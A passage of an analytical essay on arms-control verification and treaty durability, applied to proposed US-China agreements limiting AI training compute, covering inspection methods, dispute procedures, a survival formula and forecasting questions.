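Satellites miss too much cheating for the agreement to hold. Inspections solve that problem if they reveal nothing else. In the last column, inspectors also learn how to fight the country more effectively. The watching state then expects to do better in a conflict, so it has less reason to offer generous peace terms. The inspected state expects to do worse if punished, so it values the weapon more. The agreement fails even though inspectors are just as likely to catch cheating.

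Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three periods that together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. They argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War because it feared the United States would use the inspectors' findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was still hiding weapons. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on inspections because it feared German rearmament. The most successful agreements of that period covered large warships, which spies could count. In the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside, and the two sides accepted inspections only when they thought these would reveal relatively little else.

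The historical evidence is persuasive about why governments often refuse inspections, but less persuasive as a complete explanation of why arms control is rare. Better access would not have kept Japan in the Washington naval treaty, for example. The theory only has to explain which treaties include inspections, though, and it does that well.

Verified and unverified treaties seem to be poor comparisons for each other. Some treaties lack inspections because satellites are good enough, and others because few members want the weapon. Negotiators add inspections when a weapon is valuable and hard to see from outside, and those conditions also make cheating tempting and disputes serious. Treaties with inspections would therefore tend to have shorter lives even if inspections did no harm. In many of these cases, the realistic alternative to a treaty with inspections was no treaty. A dataset of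 agreements that took effect also leaves out those that failed because governments could not agree on verification.

Selection can also make verified treaties look more durable. Governments are more likely to admit inspectors when relations are improving, as they were in the late 1980s, and good relations help any treaty survive. Nobody has measured which bias is larger, so correcting for selection would not necessarily show that verification doesn't shorten treaties' lives.

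Any bias from strict inspections keeping doubtful countries from joining looks small. Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Sealed*, looked for a similar effect in the Uppsala data by measuring the share of countries that had signed an agreement but not ratified it. They found no statistically significant link between this share and the number of verification methods, and the share was slightly smaller for agreements with more methods. They suspect that domestic politics matters more. However, their measure misses countries that never signed, which are the ones strict inspections would be most likely to keep away.

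### What a better test would need

Researchers in other fields have dealt with some of these problems through survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko used it to test whether treaties approved by two-thirds of the Senate last longer than executive agreements, which presidents can conclude without that vote. Among 7,966 international agreements that the United States signed between 1982 and 2012, treaties lasted significantly longer, even after he allowed for other differences. The study doesn't examine verification, but its method would suit the question.

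Survival analysis counts an agreement that is 20 years old and still in force as having lasted at least 20 years, so it does not mistake a young agreement for a short-lived one. This would correct the most serious fault in Budlong's study, and she suggests such a model for future work. Nyarko's main model, a Cox model, estimates how much each feature of an agreement multiplies its risk of ending at any given age. For example, if verification doubled the annual risk of ending from 2 to 4 per cent, the share of agreements surviving 20 years would fall from 67 to 44 per cent.

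Nyarko's control variables included the subject of each agreement, the president who signed it and the strength of the president's party in the Senate. A study of arms control would need different variables.

| What to record | Why it matters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parties | Either party can end a two-party treaty | INF Treaty |
| Planned end date or successor | Expiry and replacement are not breakdowns | START |
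| Value of the banned weapon | Governments easily keep promises that cost little | Seabed Treaty |
| Relations when the parties signed | Distrustful governments ask for more checks | Moscow Treaty, signed without any |
| Verification in each year | Checks can stop while a treaty continues | INF inspections, which ended in 2001 |
| Governments in power | One leader may end several agreements | US exits between 2018 and 2020 |

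Controlling for exposed violations from the start would remove the effect that the strong claim predicts. Researchers would do better to estimate the whole effect of verification first, then test whether a treaty's risk of ending rises after an exposure, and whether it rises more when inspectors found the violation. If verified treaties ended sooner even when nobody had exposed any cheating, selection would be a more likely explanation than exposure.

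Researchers need a separate model to study compliance. Nyarko chose to study how long agreements last partly because compliance is hard to define and measure, and because a breach of a tax treaty is difficult to compare with a breach of a nuclear one. For arms control, researchers would need to estimate how likely outsiders were to notice a violation of each treaty and adjust the recorded violation rates accordingly. They could get some idea from violations that came to light decades later, like the Soviet germ weapons programme, but they would still have to guess at violations nobody has discovered.

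The greatest obstacle is the small number of agreements that have ended. Researchers would need about 65 endings to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubled risk of ending at the usual level of statistical significance, even if half the agreements were verified and the two groups were otherwise alike. Controlling for the differences in the table would require more. Nyarko's data included roughly 1,500 endings, but only a handful of Budlong's 29 agreements had ended without a successor when she wrote, so even a large effect of verification could have gone undetected among them.

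## Proposed AI agreements and how they would end

No AI agreement with verification exists, and no government has announced that it is negotiating one. By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed only to discuss the risks of AI, warn each other of serious incidents and keep people involved in military decisions. Researchers have drafted agreements that would limit how companies and governments build AI.

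### What governments have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi set up an AI dialogue and a warning channel at a summit in Washington in September. Both governments said the dialogue was meant to "exchange views on risks and benefits", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel will let either side promptly warn the other, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Neither arrangement limits AI, so there is nothing to verify.

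Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would limit the use of AI, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how it would work. Satellites can photograph a strike but can't show whether an officer or a program ordered it, so even if the understanding lasts for decades, that will be poor evidence that either side obeyed it.

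In September about 20 countries called for mandatory testing of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones), shared reporting of incidents and possibly a UN-backed body, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) notes that the United States and China did not join them. The US government was rejecting any push to regulate AI, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

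Some leading companies support international checks. At a UN Security Council meeting, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed evaluation and verification systems for frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI wants an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when needed, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. On 9 November both companies signed the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), along with eight other companies and the leaders of six countries, including France and Canada. The signatories promised common methods of evaluation and independent testing, but national authorities would oversee the companies.

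### What researchers propose to limit

The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit how many operations a developer may use to train a model. Training with more than 10^24 operations would be illegal, and training with between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the ban would cover training runs as large as some that companies had already completed by 2025.

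The coalition would also restrict research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that such research cuts the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer need approval. Technical progress never weakened the INF Treaty's 500-kilometre limit in this way.

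In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a similar cap among NATO members and China, but expects AI to keep improving through better data and algorithms. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty whose requirements would apply above a computing threshold.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check compliance with many possible rules, including limits on deployment. One such rule might require developers to test whether a model helps people obtain weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unacceptable risk before releasing it widely.

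### How ready the checks are

Training frontier AI models requires thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can physically look for. Inspectors would have to confirm what known data centres are doing and check that nobody is running hidden ones. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent methods for doing this.

| Method | How it would work | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
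| Chip security features | Chips record their own activity for confidential analysis | Some exist, but insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Needs new equipment and analysis methods |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare measurements with declared work and rerun samples | Needs new equipment and analysis methods |
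| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Agencies already have these skills |

Scher and colleagues would add a register of chips. The coalition would track new chips from the factory and find existing ones through supply records, electricity use and challenge inspections. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips.

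Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can limit frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. That goal is plausible, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round the chip features and monitoring devices until engineers make substantial progress. An accord signed soon would therefore depend mostly on inspectors, spies and insiders. Insiders did the most to expose the Soviet germ weapons programme, but only after more than 15 years.

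### Responding to a violation

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement governed by an executive council, with the United States and China as its first members. A technical body would coordinate the checks, and both countries could also run their own. The council could easily deadlock if either country accused the other. The draft includes a process for resolving disputes, meant to prevent unnecessary "Protective Actions". Penalties would start with diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and the coalition could go on to disrupt a violator's AI development by other means. The 2025 bombing of Iran shows the danger of going that far, because it led to inspectors losing most of their access.

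Finke assumes that violations might lead to sanctions or referral to the UN Security Council, and that a government would comply mainly to protect its reputation. The Security Council is poorly suited to settling such cases because the United States and China could each veto action against themselves.

Finke also mentions a more ambitious idea, which is to give each party a digital key to the others' AI data centres so that it can stop them by withholding the key. This would partly answer Iklé's question about what happens after detection, because the injured country could respond without leaving the agreement. It would also give governments a powerful new way to coerce each other. Russia and Iran withheld inspections for leverage in other disputes, and a government could withhold a key for the same reason. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

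Publishing a finding could also do harm. Baker and colleagues favour confidential analysis and non-public whistleblowing, mainly to protect sensitive information. Carnegie and Carson's model suggests another reason for keeping findings private, since other states might copy an exposed violation. That risk seems greater for AI than for germ weapons, because nearly every government wants more capable AI.

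### When the limits would end

Finke examined eight past agreements or groups of agreements, including START, the NPT and the Paris climate agreement. None set out conditions for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose. Most of their exit terms covered states that wanted to leave early. An AI accord would also need terms for ending the whole agreement, because its members would be giving up large economic benefits and would want to know when they could have them.

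The ideal condition would measure the real danger, even if companies tried to satisfy it only on paper, and governments would be able to agree on whether it had been met. These aims conflict, as the main options show.

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Nobody can dispute that it has arrived | AI may still be dangerous, and companies can prepare to race |
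| No serious AI incidents | Fairly easy to check | Someone could cause incidents to keep the limits in place |
| Experts agree that AI is safe enough | Closest to the agreement's purpose | Governments may weigh the risks differently |
| Countries create a joint AI project | Members could slow down together | Needs rare cooperation, and an essential member could block it |

Finke recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits on AI. The conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society, and the parties would then have to accept them. If the parties could not agree by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. Finke bases the proposal on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members promised research before they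 agreed on cuts, but would impose the AI limits from the start.

A party could leave sooner by citing extraordinary events and giving four months' notice. Finke bases that figure on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. If a country outside the agreement obtained enough chips to catch up, members would have time to leave before it finished building a data centre. The ABM and INF treaties required six months' notice, and the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention require three. Finke would omit the exit clause if no outsider could build frontier AI.

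Scher and colleagues want the limits to last until AI is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they say could take decades. They suggest conditions for lifting the limits, such as a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend). If they are right about the danger, a five-year term could end much too early. But governments' views of AI are likely to change quickly, and an accord with no early prospect of revision would probably lose members that disliked its terms, as the Washington naval treaty lost Japan.

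### How AI differs from weapons

Cheating on an AI agreement could be very fast. The Krasnoyarsk radar would have taken years to finish, and Russia needed about a decade to develop and deploy the 9M729. The table shows how long hidden H100 chips would take to reach the limit of 10^24 operations if each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, about half its rated speed for low-precision calculations.

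| Hidden chips | Approximate cost at 2025 prices | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | $500,000 | 2 years |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 12 days |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 28 hours |

Even the six months that the United States took to accuse the Soviet Union over the radar would give a violator with 1,000 chips enough time to train a model above the limit. But crossing the limit would not by itself give a country superintelligence, since companies have already trained models larger than it allows. Other countries would need to detect the violation before the violator gained a dangerous lead, and nobody knows how long that would take.

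Evidence about AI is also likely to be ambiguous. The same chips can train a new model or run an old one, much as the same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon. Even honest declarations may not match an inspector's results exactly, because running a model twice can produce slightly different outputs.

Even a small error rate can produce false alarms when there are many checks. Suppose inspectors check 200 data centres every month, and one check in 1,000 wrongly suggests a violation. They would make 2,400 checks a year and raise two or three false alarms. If they accused a country only when two independent methods agreed, they would make a false accusation about once in 400 years. But if each method caught 80 per cent of real violations, both would catch only 64 per cent. It would make sense to investigate after one alarm but accuse a country only when several kinds of evidence agree.

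Inspections could also reveal trade secrets. This problem is more serious than the one Coe and Vaynman describe for military secrets, because anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model itself, while an inspector who sees a missile still doesn't have one. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. Baker and colleagues propose to reduce the risk by having secure equipment analyse the data, so that inspectors needn't see it. Both governments would have to trust that equipment, and no tested version exists yet.

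Private companies might break the rules without their government's knowledge. Scher and colleagues would make each government responsible for preventing violations on its territory. A company's breach might be easier to resolve than a secret state programme, because the government could close the project without admitting that it had lied, but the accuser would have to believe that the government was innocent. The Soviet Union hid its germ weapons programme inside a civilian drug business, so a rival might reasonably suspect that a company was acting for the state. Opening the site quickly would probably be the government's best defence.

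### Whether checks would hold an accord together

Most advocates of AI agreements consider verification essential. Baker and colleagues point out that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust rivals to do the same. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Thiergart, makes a similar case for checks on an agreed slowdown. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that trusted and confidential checks could help prevent an AI arms race. Scher and colleagues expect that, without a thorough search for existing chips, the United States and China would each assume that the other is hiding some. That suspicion could undermine an agreement even if both were keeping it.

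A sceptic can accept that verification helps governments reach an agreement but still expect verification to cause its collapse later. Inspectors can never prove that a country has no hidden chips, so each unexplained electricity bill or missing shipment could start a dispute. A government that thought a rival was months from a decisive lead might restart its own AI training before investigators had finished.

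The number of disputes alone is unlikely to end an agreement. Governments argued for years over Soviet and Russian conduct without leaving the treaties, and a false alarm doesn't appear to have ended a treaty in any of the cases examined so far. The sceptic is more convincing about speed, because those governments usually had time to wait. Scher and colleagues accept that leaving existing chips in place shortens the time available to stop a violator. If countries dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild.

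The level of the limit therefore affects how safely governments can argue. If the limit is well below what the best models already use, a country that slightly exceeds it gains little, and investigators have time. A limit close to that level leaves less room for error. But low limits require governments to give up the most, so they are the hardest to accept.

Governments could also limit only what they can already see. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recalls that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a complete nuclear test ban differed only in the number of on-site inspections allowed each year. Moscow would accept up to three, and Washington wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and that summer they instead banned tests everywhere except underground, which let them rely on their own instruments. That treaty is still in force. An AI equivalent might cover only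 the largest data centres. It would probably cause fewer disputes, but it would miss smaller hidden projects, just as the 1963 treaty let underground testing continue.

### Terms for handling a disputed finding

An AI accord would need a dispute body that meets quickly. The INF Treaty's commission did not discuss the 9M729 missile until more than two years after the public accusation. Even the 24 days that the Iran deal allowed for access disputes could be too long, since 1,000 hidden chips could reach the computing limit in half that time. The accused country could pause the suspected work within a day or two while the body examined the evidence. Including members from countries other than the United States and China could prevent the body from deadlocking.

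First findings should usually be confidential, but the accused government has to see enough evidence to answer them. Private talks helped settle the RS-24 dispute, whereas Washington's first public accusation over the 9M729 gave Russia no details to respond to. A deadline would keep confidentiality from being used to hide violations. For example, the inspectorate could report to all members after 30 days unless the accused government had corrected the problem.

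Penalties should begin with easily reversed steps, such as extra inspections or a temporary cut in the computing power a country may use, with withdrawal as the last resort. Refusing inspectors access needs its own penalty. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could treat a refusal as a procedural violation or as a sign of a substantive one. Under New START, the United States could wait while Russia kept inspectors out because it remained fairly confident about the number of Russian warheads. Governments would have much less reason to be patient if inspectors lost access to a large data centre for a month.

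A fixed term gives an unhappy government a date to wait for, which may discourage it from leaving early or exaggerating a violation. But the accord can also lapse by accident when the term ends, as New START nearly did in 2021. The NPT had a better renewal procedure. Its members could extend it by majority vote after 25 years, and in 1995 they made it permanent. The parties to an AI accord could similarly hold a renewal conference a year before the end date and let a majority that included the main AI powers decide. Under Finke's main recommendation, renewal would require the parties' agreement, so one major government could end the accord by refusing to renew it, without accusing anyone or giving notice.

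## Forecasting survival and compliance separately

The earlier example of 20 invented treaties showed that verification can improve compliance but shorten the treaties' lives. A simple formula shows when this happens. Its inputs are also invented, so the results illustrate how the two rates behave and do not predict how long any real treaty will last.

Let the annual risk of ending be

*h* = *b* + *xdv*.

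Here *b* is the yearly risk that the treaty ends for reasons other than cheating, such as a change of government. The chance that a party violates the treaty in a given year is *v*, the chance that others detect and expose the violation is *d*, and the chance that an exposed violation ends the treaty is *x*. Detection also deters cheating, so

*v* = *v*₀(1 − *kd*),

where *v*₀ is the yearly chance of a violation if nobody could detect it, and *k* measures how strongly detection deters. Suppose *b* is 1 per cent, *x* is 0.5, *v*₀ is 10 per cent and *k* is 0.9.

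| Chance of detection (*d*) | 0% | 20% | 55% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a violation | 10% | 8.2% | 5.05% | 1.45% |
| Yearly chance of an exposed violation | 0% | 1.6% | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| Annual risk of ending | 1.0% | 1.8% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| Chance of lasting 20 years | 82% | 69% | 62% | 71% |

Raising detection from zero to 95 per cent cuts violations by about 85 per cent but lowers a treaty's chance of lasting 20 years from 82 to 71 per cent.

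Treaties end soonest under middling verification because cheating ends a treaty only if it is exposed. Weak checks expose little of the cheating, and strict checks deter most of it. At 55 per cent detection, parties still cheat about half as often as they would with no checks, and more than half of the cheating is caught. The risk from exposure peaks when *d* equals 1/(2*k*), which is 56 per cent here. If *k* is below 0.5, the peak lies beyond 100 per cent, so every improvement in detection shortens the treaty's life.

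The dip also depends on deterrence rising smoothly with the chance of detection, which it may not. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an AI pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Each government cheats only if it finds a secret advance worthwhile, so it complies once the chance of detection reaches a threshold. In the paper's main example, a 32 per cent chance of detection in time is enough to deter cheating, even though a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. If real governments behaved like this, middling verification might be enough to secure compliance.

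### When verification lengthens a treaty's life

Comparing verification with zero detection understates its benefit, because countries have satellites and spies whether or not a treaty provides for inspections. With these numbers, a strictly verified treaty lasts longer than an unverified one if outside intelligence alone would expose more than about 16 per cent of violations. If intelligence alone would expose 55 per cent, adding inspectors who raise detection to 95 per cent improves the rates of both survival and compliance.

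Verification may also reduce the other risks to a treaty by reassuring the parties. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification can give countries more confidence that others are keeping their commitments. At 95 per cent detection, exposed violations add 0.69 percentage points to the annual risk that the treaty ends. A treaty with strict verification is therefore more likely to last than one with no detection if reassurance cuts *b*, the annual risk from other causes, from 1 per cent to below about 0.31 per cent. If *b* falls to 0.2 per cent, the verified treaty has an 84 per cent chance of lasting 20 years, compared with 82 per cent for the unverified one.

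Reassurance would have to remove more than two-thirds of the risk that elections, wars and changing interests pose to a treaty, which would be difficult. Inspections could hardly have reduced that risk so much for the Iran deal.

False accusations make the gap harder to close. Suppose inspectors wrongly accuse an honest party in 2 per cent of years, and a false accusation is as likely as a true one to end the treaty. The annual risk then rises by one percentage point, and the chance of lasting 20 years at 95 per cent detection falls to about 58 per cent. Reassurance alone could no longer close the gap, even if it cut *b* to zero. It could do so only if the rate of false accusations were below about 0.6 per cent a year.

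The formula therefore supports caution about announcing findings. In the earlier example of 200 data centres, inspectors who made an accusation after every alarm would make two or three false accusations a year, which would probably end the accord within its first year if *x* is 0.5. Waiting until two methods agreed would nearly eliminate false accusations but would cut detection from 80 to 64 per cent. The accord would then have about a 61 per cent chance of lasting 20 years.

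### Choosing inputs for an AI accord

History is a much better guide to some of these inputs than to others.

| Input | What history offers | Likely effect of AI's speed |
|---|---|---|
| Other causes of ending (*b*) | A usable base rate | Higher |
| Chance that exposure ends the accord (*x*) | A dozen well-known disputes | Probably higher |
| Chance of detection (*d*) | Little that applies to AI | Lower, unless checks keep up |
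| Violations if undetectable (*v*₀) | Almost nothing | Higher |
| Strength of deterrence (*k*) | Almost nothing | Lower |
| False accusations | No clear case that ended a treaty | Higher |

Nyarko's data give a starting point for *b*. About 20 per cent of the 7,966 American agreements went out of force over roughly 130,000 agreement-years, or about 1.2 per cent a year. That figure includes expiries, and most of the agreements covered less contentious matters than arms control. The agreements that ended had lasted 7.3 years on average, but estimating the annual risk from that average ignores the 80 per cent still in force and gives about 14 per cent, which is more than ten times too high.

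The *b* for an AI accord should probably be higher than 1.2 per cent. Finke assumes that the United States leads China by only about seven months, so a modest change could upset the bargain.

Two of the 12 publicly charged violations compared earlier were followed by the end of an agreement, which puts *x* at one in six. At that value, the chance of lasting 20 years varies only between 74 and 82 per cent across all levels of detection, and reassurance need only cut *b* to about 0.77 per cent for strict verification to come out ahead. That sample of famous disputes probably overstates *x*, but an accord that depends on two countries is more fragile than most of the treaties in the sample, which would make *x* higher.

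Speed should raise *x*, because an injured government has less time to wait for diplomacy. Gan estimates how fast that time could shrink. At the start of the pause, a follower that cheats needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. By then, monitoring has to be about twice as intense to deter cheating as well as it did at first. In the main example, after about 19 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than the governments are willing to pay. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this period to almost 32 months, and doubling it rules out the pause from the start.

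Gan warns that these dates are not estimates of how long a treaty would last, because they rest on invented national payoffs and the assumption that every finding is true. The general point still matters to forecasters because it means the annual risk could rise every year. A formula with a constant *h* would then be too optimistic about later years.

The danger of AI may instead lower *x*. In a scenario Gan uses, where an all-out race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would rather keep pausing than respond to cheating. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research has made a race less deadly. Until then, exposing a violation would neither end the accord nor deter cheating. A forecaster who lowers *x* should therefore consider whether to raise *v*.

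The temptation to cheat depends on what a short head start is worth. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats this as the key to stability and argues that the best agreement is the one that least improves the first defector's chance of winning the race. It warns that agreements relying on verification alone could become unstable. If a few weeks' lead could be decisive, *v*₀ would be high and *k* low, since a violator might expect to win before anyone could respond.

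The chance of detection, *d*, is the hardest input to estimate for AI. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that checking compliance with rules on data centres could be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that a determined state might spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks. Baker and colleagues point out that such a state would choose the weakest part of the system. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of cheating in declared data centres but only 30 per cent in hidden ones, *d* is close to 30 per cent.

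A forecaster also needs a separate *d* for small projects. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that inspectors could find a facility with computing power equal to 10,000 H100 chips, but 1,000 of these chips could break the proposed training limit in 12 days. The estimate relies on a single analysis, and the paper says that active concealment needs more study.

*d* is also unlikely to stay constant. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) expect the technology for hiding nuclear programmes to improve steadily because commercial AI drives it. They expect detection to improve in jumps after crises, as it did after the discovery of Iraq's programme in 1991. If AI verification follows that pattern, *d* will decline between crises.

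A rough calculation shows how these pressures could combine. Suppose AI's speed doubles *v*₀ to 20 per cent and raises *x* to 0.9, while the other inputs stay the same. With no detection, an accord has a 95 per cent chance of surviving a five-year term, but the chance of five years without a violation is only 33 per cent. With 95 per cent detection, the chance of survival falls to 84 per cent, and the chance of five years without a violation rises to 86 per cent.

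### Writing the forecast questions

Forecasters often ask about formal exit because it is easy to check. Manifold's *Will any country formally leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2025?* excluded violations and did not count notice alone. A question listed in Orrery's *Will Iran withdraw from the NPT before 2027?* requires only a formal written notice. Since withdrawal takes three months, a notice given in November could count as an exit that year under the second wording but not the first.

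Neither wording measures whether a country is applying the treaty. The background to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Before 1 January 2025, will Iran announce that it will leave* noted that Iran had not officially left the nuclear deal but had stopped carrying out its nuclear commitments.

Questions about accusations have the opposite problem. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will a JCPOA participant country begin the process of imposing “snapback” sanctions* depended on whether a member of the deal sent the Security Council a letter by the end of 2024 charging Iran with significant non-performance. Britain, France and Germany began that process only in August 2025, after six years of open breaches. The question was therefore a poor test of Iranian compliance, because the answer depended on how long European governments were willing to wait.

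Suppose the United States and China sign an accord that caps the computing power used to train an AI model, and it takes effect on 1 January 2028. Forecasters could ask four questions about its first five years.

| Outcome | Question | Rules for awkward cases |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Will the accord legally bind both countries on 31 December 2032? | Suspension, or notice that has not yet taken effect, counts as Yes. Expiry counts as No, even if a new accord replaces it. |
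| Applied | Will both governments be applying the cap on that date? | No if either has announced that it has stopped, or if they have raised the cap above any planned training run. |
| Accused | By that date, will either government or the inspectorate formally accuse a party of exceeding the cap? | Yes even if the accused party denies it. Complaints about access do not count. |
| Obeyed | Did both countries keep every training run within the cap from 2028 to 2032? | A panel chosen in advance gives a probability in 2042, using all the evidence then public. |

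The rule about raising the cap is necessary because, as Finke notes, a high enough cap would amount to ending the agreement. Refused inspections need a separate forecasting question because an agreement without verification has no inspections to refuse.

Only the last question concerns true compliance. The long delay before it can be answered is inconvenient, but even ten years can be too short. A panel that met in 1990 to judge Soviet conduct under the Biological Weapons Convention up to 1980 would have finished two years before Yeltsin admitted the violations. The panel should therefore give a probability that a violation occurred instead of treating a lack of evidence as proof of compliance.

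Questions about breaches also need a rule for countries that leave a treaty before doing what it bans. In *Will a signatory to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, Barnett asked on the forecasting site Metaculus whether a signatory would develop a nuclear weapon. A country that withdrew and then built one would have abandoned the treaty's aim without necessarily breaking its rules. For the AI accord, the panel should judge each country only on what it did while bound.

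A conditional question can help to estimate *x*: if a formal accusation occurs, will the accord stop binding either country within two years? It is riskier to compare forecasts of whether the accord will survive if it includes inspections and if it doesn't, because part of the difference would be a selection effect.

Some agreements, such as Trump and Xi's understanding on human involvement in military decisions, are too vague for any fair question about compliance.

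### The trouble with a single success rate

Forecasters who publish a single probability of "success" have to decide how to count accords that survive while a party violates them. The table applies the original invented inputs to 100 accords at each level of detection and assumes that violations are independent of the other causes that end accords.

| After 20 years | No detection | 55% detection | 95% detection |
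|---|---|---|---|
| In force, never broken | 10 | 29 | 61 |
| In force, broken at least once | 72 | 33 | 10 |
| Ended | 18 | 38 | 29 |

If success means survival, accords without detection do better, 82 to 71. If it means survival without a violation, accords with strict verification do better, 61 to 10. Averaging the results would hide the choice between these two definitions.

Calling a real agreement a success or a failure can also hide either its survival or its parties' poor compliance. The Paris climate agreement is in force, but Finke reports that only 57 of its 194 parties had submitted their latest national plans by September 2025, seven months after they were due.

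The parties' interests also differ most in the middle row. In Gan's example, a country's payoff is 2.5 if both sides pause, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it pauses while its rival secretly advances. By those values, an accord that survives because nobody notices the cheating leaves the honest party worse off than having no accord.
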